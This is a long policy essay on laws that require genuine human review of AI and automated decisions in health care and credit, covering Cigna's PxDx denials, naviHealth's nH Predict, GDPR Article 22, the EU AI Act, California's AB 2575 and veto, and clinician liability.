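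Human oversight of Nolla's AI loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample. If the doctor finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for acne creams, but it would not be for blood thinners, where one serious error in 200 cases could kill people.

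A California clinic could not run the later stages of this pilot under AB 1979, because the AI would independently do something that requires a licence. Utah's approach usefully produces evidence before the state removes the human, but it depends on the reviewing doctor noticing errors and on the state being willing to stop a pilot that goes badly.

Utah requires a human to make the decision to refuse coverage, but not the decision to prescribe a cream. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to protect patients from decisions against their interests, because an insurer gains when its software refuses care, whereas a patient who gets a prescription usually wanted one. But a company that earns money from each prescription also has a reason to make its AI prescribe too readily. The judges in the Painless Parker case had a similar concern when they barred companies from dentistry.

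The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a model act that takes a similar approach to Utah's pilots. The institute argues that the law should not protect existing professionals from competition. This is a serious argument, given that doctors used the corporate practice of medicine doctrine against cheaper competitors. A rule that only a human may decide guarantees work for licensed professionals, whether or not they make better decisions than the software.

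The history of AB 1979 partly supports the argument, since a nurses' union sponsored the bill and its members' jobs were at stake. But doctors are incumbents too, and their association opposed the strictest version because it would have taken away tools they use. So the professions do not simply want to keep AI out, although each may prefer rules that preserve its own role.

Another argument for non-delegation rules does not depend on whether humans are more accurate than AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions pointed out that AI systems owe no duties to patients and that no licensing board can discipline them for a mistake. A state could partly address this by requiring the company that sells the AI to carry insurance and pay for any harm. That would compensate patients, but it would not give them someone who has examined them and can depart from the usual treatment when their case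 is unusual. Having such a person could matter a great deal when sepsis is suspected, though few patients with mild acne would miss it.

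## When does human review count as a real decision?

If signing counts as deciding, an organization can satisfy a non-delegation rule with a doctor who only signs. The best-known dispute about this concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

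That comes to 100 hours of review, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. At one minute per claim, the same refusals would have taken 5,000 hours and kept about 15 doctors busy full time.

### How PxDx worked

Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared the codes on a claim with the list and paid the claim automatically if they matched. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim. Every month the directors received a spreadsheet showing how many of these cases they had handled.

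The system saved money because an ordinary refusal, which passes through a nurse and a doctor, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. It added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so a review that cost more than this would have wiped out the saving.

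One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D, but Cigna said the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one generally requires a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

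A doctor who saw only billing codes might never have learned that van Terheyden's pain was the reason for the test, however long they looked. But the second doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still got the answer wrong, so access to them doesn't guarantee a good decision either.

### Cigna's reply

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology with no algorithms or AI. The company says it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it processed this way. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Cigna also says that patients had already been treated, that their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused claim. It says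 the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

In court, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A fixed set of matching rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the label matters little because California's rule concerns who refuses the claim, whatever software the insurer uses.

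Cigna's best argument is that matching codes is clerical work, and that having a doctor study each mismatch would add cost without changing many results. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. That may be true, and it would be a fair reason to ask legislators to let software deny cheap claims, but it doesn't help Cigna much under a rule that already requires a doctor to decide.

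### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that it had violated its own insurance plans and state law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and California law allows only licensed professionals to refuse coverage on medical grounds. Cigna answered that doctors did make the decisions, using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. On the California law, he said that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

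Drozd made these rulings before any trial and had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient usually can't see how an insurer reached its decision, which makes a sham review hard to challenge.

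A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that a fourth patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients planned to ask the court in October to let them sue on behalf of a larger group. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

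### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

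A company could try to avoid Article 22 by putting a human between the software and the outcome. The SCHUFA case tested a version of this in which the human worked for another company. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. The case went to the CJEU, the EU court that also decided the Halmer case. According to its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score but did not disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this left a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it without the information.

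The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a "preparatory act". The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

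The most useful evidence under this test is how often the outcome follows the score. The court relied on the German court's account that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and it did not need to find that the lender's staff were careless. This makes sense for a law that gives people a right to an explanation, since OQ needed one whether or not the score was accurate.

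The test applies less clearly to a doctor who usually follows an AI recommendation. A doctor who has examined the patient has information that didn't come from the software, and might have reached the same conclusion without the software. To show that the doctor drew strongly on the score, a critic would want cases where the score and the other evidence conflicted. If the doctor followed the score in nearly all of those cases, the score probably determined the doctor's decisions.

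The EU's data protection authorities had already addressed token review in their guidelines on Article 22, which say that a company cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An investigator could therefore prove a breach by showing that the reviewer had no power to reverse the result or never saw the relevant data. On ProPublica's account, PxDx would fail because its reviewers did not see that data.

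### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what counts in particular kinds of case.

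This definition narrows the loophole that the word "solely" leaves in some American insurance laws. A human must also be involved when the decision is made, so a right to appeal afterwards would not make up for a first review without real human involvement. This matters when few people appeal, and Cigna expected only 1 in 20 to do so.

But the Act also relaxed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organizations may now make many significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention when asked. Decisions that use health data are still more tightly restricted, so the definition of meaningful involvement still matters a great deal in medicine.

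Time per case and access to the record would probably be the strongest evidence of a breach. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a file that takes two minutes to read has not considered it. The process Cigna describes would be harder to judge, because a doctor can quickly compare two codes with a policy. A regulator would have to decide whether the reviewer must consider the patient or only check that the software applied its rules correctly. If checking were enough, a human would be "involved" in every refusal without asking whether the rule suited the case.

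### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and emergency triage, and many medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

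These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

A breach of Article 14 would mostly show up in the product and its documents. The screen might offer no way to reject a recommendation, or the maker might not have told users how often the system is wrong. An investigator at the hospital or bank would check whether the overseers had training, whether they could change a result without someone else's permission, and whether their employer gave them enough time per case to use the powers the system gave them.

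But accepting every recommendation does not alone prove a breach. Like California's AB 1979, the article mainly protects the reviewer's ability to judge, and warning people about automation bias doesn't necessarily stop it. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requires them to make a judgment, though both can still approve a match without examining it carefully.

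Article 14 also might not apply to simple code-matching like PxDx, which may not count as AI. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by humans, even though an empty review of such software's output can harm patients too.

### Can a clinician check the reasons?

The FDA exempts some advisory software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. In its January 2026 guidance, the agency expects the maker to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The clinician should also learn details specific to the patient, such as whether an important test result was missing.

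Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic. If it shows the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied, a doctor can notice that the kidney result is a week old. If it shows only a dose and a confidence score, the doctor can accept or reject the advice but has no good way to check it.

The relevant evidence is what appears on the screen and in the instructions. A tester could also give clinicians recommendations with known mistakes and see whether they can find the mistakes from the information provided, in the time they normally have. If they can't, the maker has a weak claim to the exemption. The clinicians' override rate in ordinary use is poor evidence of this, because they can reject advice without understanding it.

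Software that fails the test counts as a device, so the FDA oversees its safety directly instead of relying on the clinician to catch its errors. Unlike failing the European tests, this doesn't ban the software or give patients a right to a new decision. The test describes well what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't guarantee that every reviewer will have it, because a hospital can still buy a regulated device whose reasoning nobody on the ward can follow.

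### Why a low override rate proves little by itself

An investigator can't conclude that reviewers are inattentive just because they rarely override the software, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system would rarely override it either. Suppose two insurers each use software that recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and each insurer's doctors override 20 of those recommendations, all correctly.

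| | Accurate tool, attentive doctor | Poor tool, inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | 10% |
| Patients wrongly refused | 5 | 180 |

The override rate is identical, but the second insurer wrongly refuses 36 times as many patients. More generally, if the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those mistakes, and also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct recommendations, then:

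override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate depends on three unknown numbers, so it can't determine them on its own. A high rate is therefore ambiguous too, because a nurse who dismisses every sepsis alert without reading it will also have a high override rate.

Measuring how often the software is wrong would distinguish the two insurers. An independent doctor could take a random sample of 100 refusals that the reviewers approved and decide each case from the full record, without seeing the software's recommendation. The doctor could expect to find about one wrong refusal in 200 at the first insurer and about 18 in 100 at the second. A sample of 100 would be enough to show this difference, and at ten minutes a case it would take about 17 hours. The independent doctor may make mistakes too, so two doctors would be better for difficult cases.

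The override rate is useful once the tool's error rate is known. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer approves 5,000 recommendations in a row, the reviewer has approved about 100 mistakes. They may have been unable to see the mistakes rather than unwilling to look, which is a reason to check what information they had.

### Time, access and authority

The simplest thing to check is whether reviewers have the authority to change the result. If they don't, they are not making the decision, however carefully they review it. Written policies are useful evidence of that authority, but actual cases are better evidence, because an employer can give reviewers authority on paper and discourage them from using it.

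Computer logs can show whether a reviewer opened the patient's file. If the law requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, and that history was only in a file that nobody opened, the review clearly breached the requirement. A log showing that the reviewer opened the file is weaker evidence of compliance, because the reviewer may not have read it.

A very short review time can rule out real consideration, but a long one may include time spent away from the case. Averages can also hide large differences between cases. If Cigna's doctors had spent a minute on each of 1% of the 300,000 claims, that would have used half of the 100 hours and left about 0.6 seconds for each of the others. An investigator should therefore ask for the time spent on each case and compare it with how long a competent colleague takes to read the same material. A legal minimum review time would be a poor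 substitute, because staff could meet it by waiting.

Reversals on appeal are also some evidence of whether reviewers made real decisions, although people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, cited figures showing that about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures concerned prior authorization, where the insurer decides before treatment, so Rodgers could only suggest that Cigna's PxDx system might have a similar problem. A random sample of PxDx refusals would have been better evidence because it would have included patients who paid the bill without appealing.

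## What happens to a professional who disagrees with the AI?

A reviewer who has read the whole file and has the formal power to reject the software's recommendation may still approve it because they could lose their job for rejecting it. Former employees of naviHealth say they were in roughly this position. The company, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020, manages nursing home and rehabilitation care for older Americans who have just left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care each patient will need by comparing them with the records of millions of earlier patients.

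### The 1% target

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened this to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. No one can forecast an elderly patient's recovery from a broken hip that precisely. If the target applied to the average of an employee's cases, the employee could let a patient who was recovering slowly stay longer only by moving others out early.

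UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the software as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This answers the charge that software refuses care, but not the one about pressure on staff. A care coordinator who recommends ending a stay on day 20 to meet a target influences the doctor who makes the final decision, even if that doctor never sees the prediction.

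A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating more of its reviews at the time, but the figures don't measure how much nH Predict or the target contributed to the rise.

In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of physical therapy, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won more than 90% of the time. With so few appeals, those cases may have been unusually strong.

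In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. As in the Cigna case, the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, and a court can check whether the insurer kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

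*Lokken* is about what the insurer owed its patients. Evidence that staff feared for their jobs could help the families win, but it wouldn't get a dismissed employee their job back. Most American employees work at will, meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. No federal law specifically forbids dismissing someone for overriding software.

### The Right to Override Act

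In 2025, U.S. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed the *Right to Override Act*, which would require employers that use clinical decision support systems to let health care professionals override them. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill covers more people than its title suggests. It protects doctors who treat patients at a hospital but aren't employed by it, and licensed staff who make coverage decisions for a health plan. A nurse at naviHealth or a medical director at Cigna would probably qualify. The bill's definition of a decision support system includes software based on clinical guidelines as well as software trained on data, so a hospital could not avoid the law by replacing its AI alert with a simple checklist program.

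A professional could override an AI output if they judged at the time that doing so was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer could not punish them for it, including by dismissing them, giving them a bad performance review or a worse schedule, or withdrawing their permission to treat patients at the hospital. Because the rule depends on what the professional thought at the time, it would protect some overrides that turned out badly. In such cases, a hospital would presumably reply that it was punishing a careless examination and not the override.

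The bill's most unusual part covers override data, defined as any data about whether staff follow or depart from the software's output. Employers would need a policy against sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. Employers could still study how the software performs, tell patients about decisions in their care, and use the data in lawsuits over malpractice or other violations of law.

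This would make a target like naviHealth's hard to enforce, because a manager cannot discipline people for missing a target without knowing who missed it. However, the bill forbids "sharing" the data but not collecting it, so a hospital might argue that its own computer department can pass figures to its own managers. An employer would also need the same data to find out whether a particular reviewer was approving everything unread or a particular nurse was dismissing every alert. Without it, the employer might have to audit patients' records, which takes longer.

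Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override a system, and set up a committee on their AI tools. Managers could not outnumber other staff on it, unions would have seats, and it would meet at least every three months. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them. Still, a committee can deal with problems that individual overrides can't. If a sepsis alert's threshold is too low, getting it changed is better than having each nurse override the same false alarm every night.

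Two federal departments would enforce the law. The health department's Office for Civil Rights, which already handles medical privacy complaints, would fine employers that lacked the required policy, training or committee. The Labor Department would handle cases of employers punishing staff, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The worker must show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker without the override. This helps workers a great deal, since employers rarely put their real reason in writing.

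Professionals could also sue in federal court without waiting for either department. A court could award back pay and compensation for other losses, or up to three times the damages, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of punishment. For retaliation against a whistleblower, the range would be $10,000 to $100,000. The court could give the worker their job back while the case continued, which matters to a nurse who can't go two years without pay. States that accept federal money for a program would lose their usual immunity from these lawsuits, so the law could apply to public hospitals such as UC Davis.

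### California's attempt

California came closer to passing a law of this kind. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored it. She argued that employers press health care workers to defer to AI systems, and that workers risk professional and legal blame when they follow a recommendation that proves wrong.

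Under the June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), an employer could not punish a worker who cares for patients "based solely on" the worker's decision to override a software system's output or rely on it. This protection applied only if the worker was using professional judgment within the scope of their licence, and the worker still had to meet the standard of care.

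There is a good case for protecting nurses who rely on an AI system, even in a bill about the freedom to disagree with it. A hospital that buys a system, trains staff to use it and tracks how often they follow it should not be able to blame a nurse simply for having followed it. But this protection could also shield a nurse who never questions the system from discipline she deserves. An early draft carried more of this risk because it protected any compliance with technology the employer had approved. The later wording reduced the risk by requiring the nurse to use her own judgment and by preserving the standard of care.

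The word "solely" was a larger weakness in AB 2575. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse both for overriding an alert and for finishing her notes late. The hospital could argue under AB 2575 that the override was not the only reason, whereas under the federal bill the nurse would need to show only that it contributed.

The word entered the bill in April, when Ortega agreed to amendments in the Assembly's privacy committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) records that she also dropped a ban on technology that would "replace or limit" a worker's professional judgment. Technology companies had objected that the ban might stop radiologists from using software to screen images for tumors, as they have for over a decade.

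The original bill would also have required hospitals to tell staff and patients how each tool worked, who funded it and what its known biases were, 90 days before first using it. The April amendments removed disclosure to patients, and by June the bill would have required hospitals to inform staff only on request. By the final votes in late August, LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) no longer listed any change to the health code, where the disclosure rules would have gone. The protection against retaliation and a rule about lawsuits remained.

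The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed the bill in April, along with health plans and the state's chamber of commerce. They said it would burden tools that had worked for years, such as medication safety alerts, and leave clinicians less time for patients. Most of their objections concerned the disclosure rules, which legislators later cut back, but they also called the liability and labor provisions overly restrictive. The bill protected clinicians who override software, but many doctors own practices and would have been employers under the bill, and defendants if software they had chosen harmed a patient.

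Nurses had more to gain because most are employees and few choose the software they work with. National Nurses United, a national union that includes the California Nurses Association, said the bill affirmed health care workers' right to override unsafe AI outputs "without fear of retaliation".

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. The bill would have let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles disputes over unpaid wages and similar matters. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the veto message, Newsom objected that the commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise.

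The objection has some force. Suppose a nurse ignores a sepsis alert, the patient dies, and the hospital dismisses her. The hospital says it dismissed her for poor care, but she says it was for overriding the alert. To decide who is right, the commissioner, whose staff are not nurses, might have to judge whether a careful nurse would have ignored the alert.

But an agency can often decide why an employer punished someone without deciding whether that person was medically right. It can ask whether the hospital disciplined other nurses who gave similar care without overriding the AI, or whether the manager mentioned the adherence target in an email. The US Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints from airline and nuclear workers, and it generally asks whether the worker reasonably believed there was a danger, not whether an engineer would agree. For cases that do depend on a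 medical question, legislators could have let the commissioner ask the nursing or medical board for an opinion. The governor found a real gap in the bill, but a later bill could fill it fairly easily.

California already forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report concerns about patient safety, and it protects doctors who advocate for medically appropriate care. AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto, also requires reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to judge for themselves. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it said, in a response carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. Nurses who override an alert have some protection if they report it as unsafe, but less if they treat the patient differently without reporting the alert, as nurses do many times a day.

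The unions did not treat the veto as a general defeat. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom had signed seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said the unions still had work to do on AI in health care.

### Four ways a case can go

Employers can penalize a professional for disagreeing with AI, or for failing to disagree, and a patient who suffers harm can sue for negligence. The patient must usually show that the professional fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The AI may be right or wrong, and the professional may follow it or reject it, which gives four combinations.

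| | Professional follows the AI | Professional rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Usually no harm and no claim | Patient may suffer harm; the professional is liable if a careful colleague would have heeded the advice |
| **AI is wrong** | Patient may suffer harm; the professional is liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake | Usually no harm and no claim, but the employer may still object |

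Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, refused to give intravenous fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter. If his hospital had disciplined him for refusing, negligence law would not have helped him, because a patient who avoids harm has no reason to sue. He would have needed a law like the Right to Override Act.

If Hart had given the fluids and they had filled the woman's lungs, his case would have fallen in the bottom left corner. The catheter was in plain sight, so a lawyer could easily have argued that a careful nurse would have stopped. The hospital might have been liable too, both as his employer and for a protocol that made no exception for such patients. The alert would have been a weak defence, since following a machine's advice is reasonable only if a careful colleague would have followed it in the same circumstances.

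A doctor who rejects correct advice is in a different position, because the computer has recorded the warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital stays, a doctor who dismissed all 140 alerts would usually be right, but only the 20 flagged patients who had sepsis might sue. A jury would hear that the doctor ignored the software's warning, and might hear little about the 120 false alarms.

A doctor who follows correct but unusual advice still takes some legal risk. Suppose the software recommends a dose well above the normal one because it has detected that a patient needs it, and the patient has a bad reaction anyway. The doctor then has to explain why they departed from normal practice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) concluded that, under the law at the time, doctors were safest using AI to confirm what they would have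 done anyway. This protects doctors but gives up much of what AI could contribute, since advice that always matches normal practice adds little. If careful doctors begin to rely on such software, though, the standard of care may change to accept doses that are now unusual.

Courts have issued few rulings on this, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws mostly on cases about older kinds of software. Experiments with mock jurors are therefore some of the best evidence on how juries might react.

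### What mock jurors thought

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four short stories about a doctor who received advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

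When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended something nonstandard, a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Participants seem to have treated the AI's advice, and not only normal practice, as some evidence of what a doctor should do, which puts a doctor who has good reasons to disagree with it at a disadvantage.

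The study dates from before most people had used a chatbot, and public views of AI may have changed since. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a more specific situation on more than 1,300 adults. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The information about AI differed between versions. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

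| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false alarms | 49% | 73% |
| The AI missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears show a problem | 34% | 56% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the radiologist rejected a correct AI finding, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the lung cancer case than when the radiologist didn't use AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped the radiologist only slightly, and that difference could have been due to chance.

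The differences between versions are more informative than these percentages themselves, because each participant read a randomly assigned version. The percentages don't predict how often patients would win. Participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

If radiologists expect juries to think this way, they have a reason to act on every AI finding, even those they believe are wrong, because an unnecessary scan or biopsy rarely leads to a lawsuit. Most of the harm falls on the patient, as worry, expense and occasional complications, and the AI appears more persuasive than its accuracy justifies. This can happen even where no employer enforces an adherence target.

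The brain bleed results also suggest a remedy, which is to tell jurors what share of the AI's alarms are false. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the penalty for rejecting a correct one disappeared. In the earlier sepsis example, about 86% of alerts would be false alarms. But the same information made less difference in the lung cancer case, so it may not always be enough. It also helps only if the hospital or the developer has measured the error rate and the doctor's lawyer can get it.

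A short note written at the time of the override should also help. "Dialysis catheter, no fluids" takes a few seconds to type and records the reason before anyone knows the result. But a nurse could not write a note for every false alarm on a busy shift, and a rule requiring one would make overriding more work than agreeing. The Right to Override Act would not keep the alert's log out of court, because its limits on sharing override data do not apply in malpractice cases.

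### Can the hospital or the developer blame the clinician?

When a clinician follows bad advice from an AI, the patient may also sue the hospital that chose the system and the company that made it. Both might prefer that the jury focus on another party's responsibility.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a hospital whose software independently cancels a patient's medication cannot argue that nobody at the hospital made the decision. The patient still has to prove the rest of the case, so the hospital is not automatically liable. The law also applies to a doctor who used the AI, so it doesn't protect clinicians in particular.

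A hospital or developer can still argue that the harm was the fault of the clinician who failed to override the AI. In law, a superseding cause is a later event so important that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Suppose a developer's software gives a dangerously low risk score to a patient with sepsis, and a doctor sends the patient home. The developer could argue that the doctor should have caught the error, and that failing to do so was a superseding cause.

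AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from using a superseding cause defence. It would still have let defendants present evidence that the clinician was partly at fault. A jury might, for example, have held the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 20%. If the developer could use the superseding cause defence and it succeeded, the developer would pay nothing, and the hospital and doctor would have to cover its half. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) presented the rule as a way to hold developers and hospitals responsible for harm.

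The rule might have changed less than the union hoped. Courts usually reject the defence when the later mistake was foreseeable, and a developer that sells a score as trustworthy can easily foresee that a busy doctor will sometimes trust it. Hospitals are also generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a hospital that blames a nurse it employs may still have to pay. The rule would have mattered most for developers, and for hospitals whose doctors are independent contractors. It would still have spared patients and clinicians from fighting over the defence in each case.

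Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message did not discuss the bill's liability rule. The governor's stated objection concerned only the Labor Commissioner, so legislators could try passing the rule separately.

### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

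One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Operators who trusted the panel made the accident worse, and early accounts focused more on their errors than on the panel's design. A clinician is in a similar position when they trust a low sepsis score without knowing that the software never received a key test result.

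Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Sometimes the nearest human really is to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, though investigators also criticized Uber's safety culture.

In medicine, insurers and hospitals usually pay the damages, so most clinicians will not lose their savings over an AI mistake. Other consequences are harder to pass on. When an insurer pays a malpractice claim for a doctor in the United States, it must report the payment to a national database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor treat patients. A licensing board can also discipline the doctor, but not the AI's developer.

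The Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. This rule is sensible for a doctor who chose the tool, understands it and has time to think. It is harsh on a doctor whose employer chose the tool and set a target for following it, because the board can discipline that doctor for following its advice and the employer can dismiss them for rejecting it.

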